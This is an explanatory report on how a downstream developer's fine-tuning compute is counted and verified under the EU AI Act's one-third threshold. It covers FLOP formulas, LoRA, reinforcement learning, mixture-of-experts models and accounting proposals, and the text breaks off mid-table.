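# Verifying how much compute a downstream developer used to fine-tune a general-purpose AI model

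## The rule that turns a fine-tuner into a provider

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. One chapter sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies build into chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. A provider is the party that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Many companies that sell AI products take a model that somebody else has trained, train it further on their own data, and offer the result.

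The legislators did not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set an indicative threshold, under which the company counts as the provider of the modified model once the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

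The company calculates that fraction itself. Outsiders can do little to check it, because companies usually keep their training data, model weights and machine logs secret. Whether anyone could verify the figure without full access to this evidence depends partly on the law and partly on cryptography, chip security and cloud companies' record-keeping.

### Training, fine-tuning and FLOP

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), calculates how much each parameter contributed to the model's errors (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce those errors. For text models, the examples consist of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

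Pre-training gives a model its general abilities through a long first training run on a very large and broad body of data. Fine-tuning trains the resulting weights further, usually on far less data and for a narrower purpose, such as answering legal questions or following a company's house style. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular variant that uses fewer resources, freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices.

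Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure an amount of computation and are sometimes confused with FLOP per second, which chip makers use to quote speed. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. For a large model of the standard design, in which every token passes through every parameter, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, used as an example below, would therefore take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

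### Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and attestations

A company can use some standard tools to convince an outsider of a claim about its training without handing over the data or the weights.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Typically the company computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of a file mixed with a random number, and publishes the hash. If it later reveals the file and the random number, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the file is the same one, because the company cannot in practice find a different file that produces the same hash. A commitment made before a dispute stops the company from rewriting its records afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that the records were originally complete or accurate.

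A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation was correct without revealing the inputs. A fine-tuner might prove that it knows a batch of data and a set of weights matching two published commitments, and that one training step on them gives the weights behind a third commitment. The other party checks the proof mathematically, and a false statement has a negligible chance of passing. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the training step itself, and the proof covers only the specific statement being proved.

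An attestation is a signed statement about what a machine ran. The signer can be a chip, using a secret key that the manufacturer placed inside it, or a cloud company confirming how many processor-hours a customer rented. The signature shows who made the statement but doesn't prove that it is true. How far the statement can be trusted depends on how trustworthy the signer is and how hard it is to tamper with the chip or bribe the cloud company's staff.

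### The one-third criterion

The rule involves two classes of model, the first of which is general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's indicative criterion is that a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. However, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is excluded if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold is included if it performs an unusually wide range of tasks. *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, an article on the technology news site The Stack, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the 10^23 FLOP threshold and another 126 that may be above it.

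The other class is general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models individually. Providers of these models have extra duties under Article 55.

Section 3.2 of the guidelines covers downstream modifiers, which are parties that change a general-purpose AI model but are distinct from the original provider and do not act on its behalf. It can be unclear whether a customer who fine-tunes through an online interface fits this description, because the customer supplies the data but the original provider's machines do the training. The European Commission intends to judge such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. The answer matters because an outsider who trains the model further can become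 a new provider. When the original provider does the same training, for however long, the Commission regards the result as the same model at a later stage.

The Commission counts a fine-tuner as a provider only if the modification makes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It borrows this idea from EU product law, where important changes to a product's original performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. Because a significant change is hard to measure, the Commission adds an indicative criterion, the one-third threshold, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

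For the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the modifier trains all the weights in the ordinary way, each token takes as much compute as it did in pre-training. The parameter count therefore cancels, and the modifier reaches the threshold after training on a third of the original number of tokens, or 5 trillion. Few companies have that much text to fine-tune on or a reason to use that much.

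The Commission expects roughly this. It writes that few modifications may meet the criterion at present, that the number may rise as modifiers use more compute, and that the rule is "primarily forward-looking". In its questions and answers on the guidelines, it goes further and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute, not a fixed number, because training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same data takes about ten times as much compute. A fixed threshold would cover developers who make modest changes to large models and miss those who thoroughly rework small ones. The Commission wants equal treatment regardless of model size, and it does not want to discourage work on smaller models. Their threshold is lower in absolute terms, but modifying them also takes less compute.

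The argument holds for the model's size but not for how long the original provider trained it. The annex to the guidelines includes sample calculations for a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, and for one of almost the same size, 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion. A modifier who trains the first model on another 8 trillion tokens uses more than a third of its original compute, but training the second on the same number of tokens uses less than a third. A longer-trained model may change less under the same further training, but the Commission does not make that case.

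Nor does it show why the fraction should be a third, and not a tenth or a half. Section 3.2 rests on an "expectation" that a modification of this size will change the model significantly. The Commission attaches three consequences to that expectation:

- The authorities, and companies that build on the modified model, may need to know about the change, so the modifier should document it.
- So much training will have used a significant amount of data, so the copyright duties should apply.
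- With a systemic-risk model, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee what such a modification does to the risk, so somebody else has to assess it.

These are sensible reasons for placing duties on whoever makes a big change, but they don't establish how big the change must be, and the section cites no experiments on the question. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. The advantage of compute is that a company can estimate it fairly easily.

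### When the original compute is unknown

A modifier cannot calculate a third of the original model's training compute without a figure for it, and many providers do not publish one. The guidelines therefore contain fallback thresholds. These apply only if the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure, for example because the original provider has not communicated it, and also cannot estimate it.

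If the original is a systemic-risk model, the fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose AI model it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

In each case the Commission set the fallback at a third of the smallest amount of compute that would normally put a model in its class. For a model that is in its class because of its compute, the fallback is therefore never more lenient than the ordinary rule, and it can be much stricter. The imaginary model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is under the systemic-risk threshold, so a modifier who knows that figure may use up to 2.1 × 10^24. A modifier who neither knows the figure nor can estimate it has to stay within 3.3 × 10^22, over sixty times less. (The fallback is more lenient than the ordinary rule for models that belong to a class despite low compute, such as one that the Commission designated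 as posing systemic risk although its training took less than 10^25 FLOP.) A modifier working near the limit thus has good reason to find out how much compute went into the original model.

### What a modifier takes on by crossing the line

For an ordinary general-purpose AI model, the added burden is moderate. Article 53 of the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their systems, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Following a recital of the Act, the European Commission limits these duties to the modification, so the modifier documents only what it changed, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it used. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it.

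Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and no monetisation, are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a data summary. The exemption is open to providers in general, so a modifier that publishes its fine-tuned weights on those terms should also be able to use it.

If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier crosses the compute threshold, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the modifier takes on the duties of a systemic-risk provider. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. These duties would be expensive and unexpected for a firm that only wanted a better legal assistant, and the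 open-source exemption is not available.

Such a modifier also has to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after meeting the criterion or learning that it will. The notification should give the estimated compute that triggered it, in FLOP to two significant figures, and explain how the modifier estimated it. Section 3.2 does not require a filing from modifiers that stay below the compute threshold, although those that claim to have stayed just below it are the most likely to face doubts.

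### How far the guidelines bind

The European Commission states that its guidelines, including the one-third threshold, are not binding on providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. However, the Commission also states that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It alone enforces this part of the Act, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. A company that ignores the threshold would therefore be relying on the Court to interpret the Act differently from the Commission.

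The criterion is also only indicative, and the Commission says that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. A modifier that used 40 per cent of the original compute could therefore argue that its model did not change significantly. It is less clear whether the Commission could pursue a modifier that used 20 per cent but changed the model a great deal. The "significant change" test would allow it. But in its questions and answers, the Commission equates the exceptional circumstances in which a modifier becomes a provider with use of more than a third of the original compute, and reassures developers that most fine-tuning falls outside them, which suggests that it could not. A company that relied on that statement would have a fair complaint if the Commission later took a different position.

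### From a fixed figure to a fraction

In April 2025, three months before publication, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the Commission, put a quite different preliminary version of the rule out for comment. Under the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a model that could generate text or images was presumed to be general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP. A modifier who placed its version on the market was presumed to be a provider if the modification took more than a third of that threshold, roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, whatever the size of the original model.

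Both numbers changed in the final text. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that the general-purpose threshold rose tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP. The Commission explains in a footnote that several of its earlier reference models came from academic groups and research non-profits and were not representative of what the Act should cover. For modifiers, the switch from a fixed figure to a fraction mattered more. The versions compare as follows for the imaginary model with all weights trained.

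| Rule | Line in FLOP | New training tokens needed to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 consultation | about 3 × 10^21 | about 7 billion |
| July 2025 guidelines, original compute unknown | about 3.3 × 10^22 | about 80 billion |
| July 2025 guidelines, original compute known | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |

A well-funded start-up could fine-tune a model on seven billion tokens. Under the April version, a fair number of companies working on large open models might have become providers, but the final version excludes nearly all of them.

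The April paper also contained a second way to become a provider of a systemic-risk model. A modifier was presumed to be one if the original model took less than 10^25 FLOP, the original compute plus the modification came to more than 10^25, and the modifier knew or could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. The AI Office argued that otherwise nobody would have assessed the risks of the combined model, since the original provider had never had a duty to do so. This route is missing from section 3.2 of the final guidelines, which give no reason for omitting it. For example, if a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, but the modification is only about 22 per cent of the original compute, so under the indicative criterion the modifier is not a provider at all.

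### The rule in 2026

The Commission has promised to review the guidelines whenever practice or technology makes it necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. It does not seem to have done either yet. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reported at the end of July 2026 that guidelines on the scope of general-purpose AI had come out on 18 July 2026, but the year is most likely a slip, since the European Commission's own page dates the document 18 July 2025. The Swedish edition of that page, *Riktlinjer om omfattningen av skyldigheterna för leverantörer av AI-modeller för allmänna ändamål* (2025), still gave the 2025 date in late August 2026 and offered no newer version. The AI Office has released a separate list of frequently asked questions, part of which deals with models that another actor modifies or fine-tunes, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose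 AI models under AI Act*. The list is explanatory, and there is no sign that it changes the threshold.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems. It could not have edited the one-third threshold, which appears only in the guidelines. Legislators could have overridden the threshold by adding a rule on modifiers to the Act, but nothing suggests that they did. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the provisions on general-purpose AI models as continuing to apply as planned. The closest thing to a change is in Mondaq's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*, which mentions more detailed duties for an original provider to cooperate with and assist a new one, with fines for failing to.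 These duties probably fall under Article 25 of the Act, which deals with companies that take over or alter high-risk AI systems. If so, a fine-tuner cannot use them to find out how much compute was used to train a model.

### Fine-tuning in American law

American legislators have preferred fixed thresholds. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. The fine-tuning threshold was three tenths of the general one, close to the Commission's fraction, but it did not vary with the original model's training compute. A model fine-tuned with fewer operations would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer's duties would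 have extended to it.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no separate threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding model. Adding the compute together in this way is much like the approach that the Commission dropped. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. Its cost threshold was lower, at $5 million, for models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it towards California's text.

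Under SB 1047, a fine-tuner would have needed to establish how much compute it used and what that compute cost, and to know that the original model was a covered model. Under SB 53 and the European guidelines, it also needs to know the original model's training compute, which the original provider may never have published.

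## How modification compute is counted

The one-third threshold compares two amounts of training compute, so the result depends on which operations count toward each. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines covers what to count, gives two formulas for estimating it and applies them to eight unnamed models. The Commission wrote it mainly for companies that train whole models, so a downstream modifier has to adapt it.

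The annex is also slightly hard to find. In paragraph 63, the Commission sets the threshold and refers the reader to paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training compute". But paragraph 115 is about enforcement in the first year, and the definition is in paragraph 118.

### Two definitions of training compute

For an ordinary general-purpose AI model, training compute means the total compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it means the cumulative compute used to train the model. Under a recital of the Act, cumulative compute covers activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The Commission considers a complete list of these activities unfeasible because methods change quickly. Its general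 rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

Both definitions concern a model's training compute, but the threshold concerns compute "used for the modification", and the Commission doesn't explain how to apply the definitions to a modification. The sensible reading is that the original model's status determines how the modifier counts both its own compute and the original provider's. It would count parameter updates for both if the original is an ordinary model, and cumulative compute for both if it is a systemic-risk model. Otherwise a modifier could count only its own parameter updates and divide them by a total that included the original provider's data generation.

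The annex's rule on existing weights needs adapting before it can be used to count modification compute. Under that rule, when a developer merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts training from existing weights, the cumulative compute of the result includes the compute that went into those weights. Fine-tuning always starts from existing weights, so if the rule applied to the modification itself, a modifier would have to add all the original compute to its own, and every fine-tune of a systemic-risk model would exceed a third of the original compute. The Commission cannot have meant that, since it expects few modifications to qualify.

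The rule does make sense for the finished model's total compute, and it can bring that total above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a modifier adds 3.5 × 10^24. The modifier becomes a provider because the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The new model's cumulative compute, including the inherited part, is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk level. The Commission dropped its April 2025 rule on adding the two amounts together, but the annex seems to have much the same effect for modifiers who cross the one-third threshold.

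Compute is harder to count for merging. A modifier can average the original weights with those of another model of the same design, using almost no compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the compute that went into the other model probably counts towards the modification and could alone exceed the one-third threshold. If the original is an ordinary model, it is unclear whether someone else's training of a different model "directly" contributed to the parameter updates.

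### What counts and what does not

The Commission gives examples of work to include in cumulative compute and a longer list of work that providers may leave out. Some of the items use technical terms. In distillation, the parent is the model whose outputs the developer trains on. A reward model scores another model's outputs during training. Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass, which developers often delete to save memory and recalculate for the backward pass.

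The Commission gave examples only for cumulative compute. The right-hand column below is therefore an inference, based on the assumption that work outside the broad definition is also outside the narrow one.

| Work | Systemic-risk original (cumulative compute) | Ordinary original (parameter updates) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes in training | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Probably does not count |
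| Training the weights of a model that is merged in | Counts | Unclear |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Almost certainly counts | Unclear |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Does not count |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour) | Does not count | Does not count |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Does not count | Does not count |
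| Training the parent model in distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Does not count | Does not count |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Does not count | Does not count |

The Commission explicitly counts the compute used to generate discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find the best 10. The same reasoning limits the exclusion for distillation. The compute used to train the parent model is excluded, but the compute used to run the parent to write private training data counts toward the cumulative total as data generation.

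An experiment is excluded only if it contributes nothing to the model except what people learn from it. An abandoned run can start to count months later if the modifier resumes training from its weights, because its updates are then part of the final model.

### Reinforcement learning

The annex does not mention reinforcement learning, although developers now rely on it heavily to improve reasoning and coding. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at a task (called rollouts), a program or a reward model scores them, and a training step makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Producing a token takes a forward pass, which uses about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training on that token takes another forward pass and a backward pass, which together use about 6 FLOP per parameter.

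If the original model is a systemic-risk model, the compute used to generate the rollouts almost certainly counts, because rollouts are private synthetic data and the forward passes that produce such data count even when the developer discards it. Training the reward model is excluded, but that exclusion does not cover running the reward model to score the rollouts, which would count under the general rule.

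For an ordinary model, there are arguments for and against counting rollouts. They are arguably part of the update, because no update could happen without them and the training program alternates between producing them and learning from them. But a rollout only supplies data. The Commission lists data generation as part of cumulative compute, and the word "directly" in the narrower definition must exclude something. Excluding rollouts fits the wording better, though it omits a large amount of compute that makes the model more capable.

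How much the count rises when rollouts are included depends on how many generated tokens the modifier discards. If it trains once on every token the model generates, the count rises by a third, from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter for each token it trains on. If it keeps one token in ten, the count rises from 6 to 26. Some waste is built into common methods. In the reinforcement-learning experiments reported in *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, the model answered each problem several times, and the researchers subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward. When all the answers to a problem earn the same reward, the difference is zero, so the compute used for those answers contributes nothing to the model's updates.

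A modifier near the threshold would do well to calculate the figure both ways and state which one it is relying on.

### Estimating from hardware

Providers may estimate compute by any method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. The European Commission expects them to document the method, their assumptions and the uncertainties. The annex describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach.

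The hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training), L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. For one of the Commission's examples, an image generator, the public documentation gives 200,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip. With a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and utilisation of 50 per cent, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

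A modifier can read N and L off a cloud bill, but U is much less certain. For the formula to work, U has to be the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that the training program achieved. Common monitoring tools use the same name for the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. That percentage can be close to 100 while the chip runs at well under half its peak speed. The Commission does not distinguish between the two measures.

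A modifier can also enter the wrong value for H, the chip's peak speed. All operations count equally under the annex, whatever their numerical precision, but chips do low-precision arithmetic faster. The peak speed of Nvidia's H100 is about 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that for 8-bit numbers. A modifier that trains in 8-bit arithmetic but enters the 16-bit speed, and assumes the usual 50 per cent utilisation, could report half the compute it used.

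Some training programs save memory by recomputing activations, and these extra operations don't count. If a program repeats the entire forward pass, the chips perform about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, of which only 6 count. A modifier that measures every operation its chips perform has to subtract the recomputation.

### Estimating from the model's architecture

The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of full passes during training by the number of operations in each, where a full pass is one forward and one backward pass. For large language models of the standard design, which the Commission calls dense, this gives the familiar approximation

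C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. D includes repeats. One of the Commission's examples has 2.6 billion parameters and went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the Commission enters about 10 trillion tokens for it. A modifier with a small dataset cannot count the dataset once and ignore the repetitions.

The formula omits the compute a language model uses to compare each token with earlier tokens in the same text, an operation called attention. This compute grows with the length of the text. In a footnote, the Commission allows the approximation if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Almost every language model meets that test, since models have hundreds of millions of parameters or more and inputs rarely exceed a few million tokens. The use of the parameter count looks like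 a copying error, because "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, applies the test to the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside the model.

The formula's omission of attention matters to anyone who fine-tunes on long documents. A typical model with 8 billion parameters has a width of 4,096. At that width, including attention would raise the formula's result by about a sixth for training texts of 8,000 tokens and double it at about 49,000 tokens. Above roughly 15,000 tokens, the omission alone exceeds the 30 per cent margin.

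The two approaches can also give very different estimates. The Commission's last example is a language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The hardware formula, again with 50 per cent utilisation, gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For 6PD to give the same figure, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. Perhaps utilisation was far below 50 per cent, or the hours included work other than ordinary training, such as running a larger parent model. The Commission gives only the hardware figure and does not discuss the discrepancy. If the real token count was similar to those of the other examples, the two estimates cannot both be within 30 per cent of the true figure.

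### A worked example

The rest of the report uses a dense model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens as its running example. This is a common size for an open model that other companies fine-tune. Its training compute is

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

For full fine-tuning, the fraction in the rule is

(6 × P × D_modification) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_modification / D_original

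so the threshold is 5 trillion tokens, as it was for the 70-billion-parameter model with the same amount of training data. For full fine-tuning of a dense model, a rule about compute is thus really a rule about tokens, provided that the texts are of similar length.

An H100 at 50 per cent utilisation performs about 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so reaching the threshold takes about 135,000 H100-hours, or less than six days on a thousand chips. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per H100-hour, this would cost around $270,000. Many start-ups could pay that, but finding 5 trillion tokens worth training on would be much harder.

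Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of text because the model generates its own. It is therefore a more plausible way to cross the threshold than ordinary fine-tuning, although early runs were far below it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, trained on 5.3 million attempts, by Thinking Machines' count. Even at 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 53 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the 5 trillion in the running example. Later runs are probably much larger.

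With a 30 per cent margin, a modifier can report a figure below the threshold when its true compute is above it. If the threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP and a modifier reports 2.0 × 10^23, the true figure could be as high as 2.6 × 10^23 and the report would still meet the Commission's standard of accuracy. To be below the threshold even if the true figure were 30 per cent higher than reported, the modifier would have to report no more than about 1.85 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3.8 trillion tokens. This assumes that the figure for the original model is exact, but it also has a margin of error.

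### LoRA and the cost of frozen weights

LoRA reduces the compute per token as well as the memory. Thinking Machines worked out by how much for a single weight matrix with d rows and d columns. For each token, full fine-tuning does three things with the matrix:

1. It multiplies the input by the matrix (forward pass).
2. It passes the error signal back through the matrix to the previous layer (backward pass).
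3. It calculates how each weight in the matrix should change (backward pass).

Each of these three calculations takes d² multiplications and d² additions. Together they take 6d² operations for d² parameters, or 6 FLOP per parameter, which is the 6 in 6PD.

LoRA freezes the matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, one with d rows and r columns and the other with r rows and d columns, where r is called the rank. Training still multiplies by the frozen matrix, because the model's output depends on it, and still passes the error back through it, because the thin matrices in earlier layers need the error signal. It skips calculating how the frozen weights should change. The thin matrices need all three calculations, which take 6dr pairs of operations. The total is 2d² + 6dr pairs, compared with 3d² for full fine-tuning.

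When r is much smaller than d, this fraction is slightly more than two thirds. With a width of 4,096, it is 68 per cent at rank 32 and 79 per cent at rank 256. A low-rank LoRA run therefore takes about 4PD, so the modifier in the running example reaches the threshold at about 7.5 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion. At rank 256, the modifier would reach it at about 6.3 trillion.

A developer can easily understate the compute of a LoRA run by entering only the trainable parameters as P in 6PD. For Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines counted 0.7 billion trainable parameters with rank 256 in every layer and 3 million with rank 1. Using those numbers would understate the compute more than eightfold at rank 256 and well over a thousandfold at rank 1. The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, which rules out this error. But entering the total into 6PD overstates the compute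 of a LoRA run by up to half. The more general formula, passes multiplied by operations per pass, gives the right answer.

The table shows how many tokens it takes to reach 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP in the running example. For data that the modifier generates, the table assumes the 8-billion-parameter model itself writes the data.

| Modification | FLOP per token trained on | Tokens to reach the threshold |
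|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on existing text | 6P | 5 trillion |
| LoRA at low rank on existing text | about 4P | 7.5 trillion |
| Full reinforcement learning, rollouts included | 8P | 3.75 trillion |
| LoRA reinforcement learning, rollouts included | about 6P | 5 trillion |
| Full fine-tuning on generated text, one sample in ten kept, generation included | 26P | about 1.2 trillion |

Developers would have little reason to put 7.5 trillion tokens of ordinary text through LoRA. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but learns less efficiently once the data exceed the capacity of its low-rank matrices. In its reinforcement-learning experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, because each attempt provides very little information for the weights to store. If a LoRA modification ever comes close to the threshold, it will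 probably be a reinforcement-learning run. It is unclear whether rollouts count toward the compute of such a run; the threshold is 5 trillion tokens if they do and 7.5 trillion if they don't.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design rather than a dense one. Parts of each layer consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in the Thinking Machines experiments, has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token.

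The Commission gives the formula 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters, only for dense models, and the final annex contains no formula for mixtures of experts. For those models, a footnote in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) specified the number of parameters active in each forward pass. The general formula gives the same result, since experts that are not used for a token perform no operations on it.

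If a modifier uses the same P for the original training and for its own, the choice makes no difference to the fraction. The fraction can be wrong when the two figures come from different sources, which may count parameters differently. For example, a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and 15 trillion training tokens has a training compute of 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP when only active parameters are counted. A modifier that also counts only active parameters crosses the threshold at 5 trillion tokens. A modifier that takes the original provider's figure but counts all 30 billion parameters in its own run would think it had crossed the threshold after half a trillion tokens. One that estimates the original compute from total parameters and its own from active parameters would think it could train on 50 trillion tokens before crossing the threshold.

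P also matters when a modifier has to use the fixed fallback thresholds, or when the modification changes the architecture. For example, developers sometimes turn a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying parts of its layers and training the copies further. If this gave the model in the running example 13 billion active parameters, training on each new token would take more compute than training on each original one, and the modifier would reach the threshold after about 3.1 trillion tokens.

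### Proposals for stricter accounting

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting much more than the Commission does. They propose seven principles for laws that rely on cost or compute thresholds. The most important is that a developer should count all the money and compute it uses to develop the final system, including recomputed activations, discarded branches of training and the training of parent models. They warn that if the count is narrow, developers can game it by shifting work into categories the law leaves out.

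Casper and colleagues' main example is distillation. DeepSeek developed its V3 model partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model, but the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute used to develop R1. They say the Commission's April 2025 draft included the compute used to train parent models. The final text excludes it, so a modifier can train a small open model on the outputs of a powerful private one and count only the compute used for that training.

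Casper and colleagues are probably right about a threshold that a developer compares only with its own compute. Their principle is harder to apply when the threshold is a fraction of the original model's compute. A modifier can estimate the original compute from the published numbers of parameters and tokens, but it cannot know how many runs the original provider abandoned. If the modifier counted all of its own compute but only the final run of the original, it would cross the threshold too early. Casper and colleagues do not try to resolve this because they explicitly leave aside how regulators should treat further development of an existing open model. For the one-third rule, the narrower definition is more practical because outsiders can estimate both the modifier's compute and the original model's.

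Some of their other principles would carry over more easily. They would exempt openly available resources, as the Commission does with public synthetic data, but suggest that regulators may still want to count anything the developer itself released within, say, the previous six months. The annex contains no such exception, so a modifier of a systemic-risk model could apparently generate a large dataset, post it online and leave the compute used to generate it out of its total.

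Casper and colleagues would also require an itemised report that auditors can check. For each activity, the developer would state its purpose, its reliance on open resources, any claim that it served only to reduce risk, and the calculation behind the compute figure. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, but a modifier below the threshold is not a provider and probably does not have to record how it reached its figure. This seems the most useful gap to close, because the figures that need checking come from modifiers that say they are below the threshold.

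Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude training that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Under the Commission's annex, such training counts because it updates parameters, and the only exempt safety work is diagnostic, such as evaluation. The Commission's rule is easier to check because nobody has to decide whether a training run made the model safer without also making it more capable.

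Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss the need for standardised estimation methods, especially for complex architectures, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre published three months after the guidelines. They list comparing the results of different measurement approaches as one possible way to verify a figure. In the running example, suppose a modifier reports full fine-tuning on 1 trillion tokens and has paid for 135,000 H100-hours. The two figures are consistent only if the chips ran at about 10 per cent of their peak speed. An auditor would know to ask why, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as many failed experiments.

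*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes "compute accounting", in which a cloud provider estimates how much compute a customer has used on its machines. The provider doesn't need to know what the customer was doing, because the customer's total is an upper limit for any single job. The limit also holds whatever the utilisation, because it can be calculated at peak speed. At that speed, an H100 working with 16-bit numbers would need about 67,000 hours to perform 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the threshold in the running example. A modifier that rented fewer hours than that, and used no other machines, cannot have crossed the threshold with its own 16-bit training. If it might have trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the limit falls to about 34,000 hours.

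## The original model's compute and repeated modifications

To show that it stayed below the threshold, the modifier needs figures for both its own compute and the original model's, and the second figure belongs to another company. In the running example, a cloud bill for fewer than 67,000 H100-hours is enough only if the original model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If the original model took half as much, the threshold is half as high and the same bill is no longer enough.

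### Who knows the original figure

Providers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code, to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign record their training compute on the code's *Model Documentation Form*, but they don't have to show that entry to the companies that build on the model.

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
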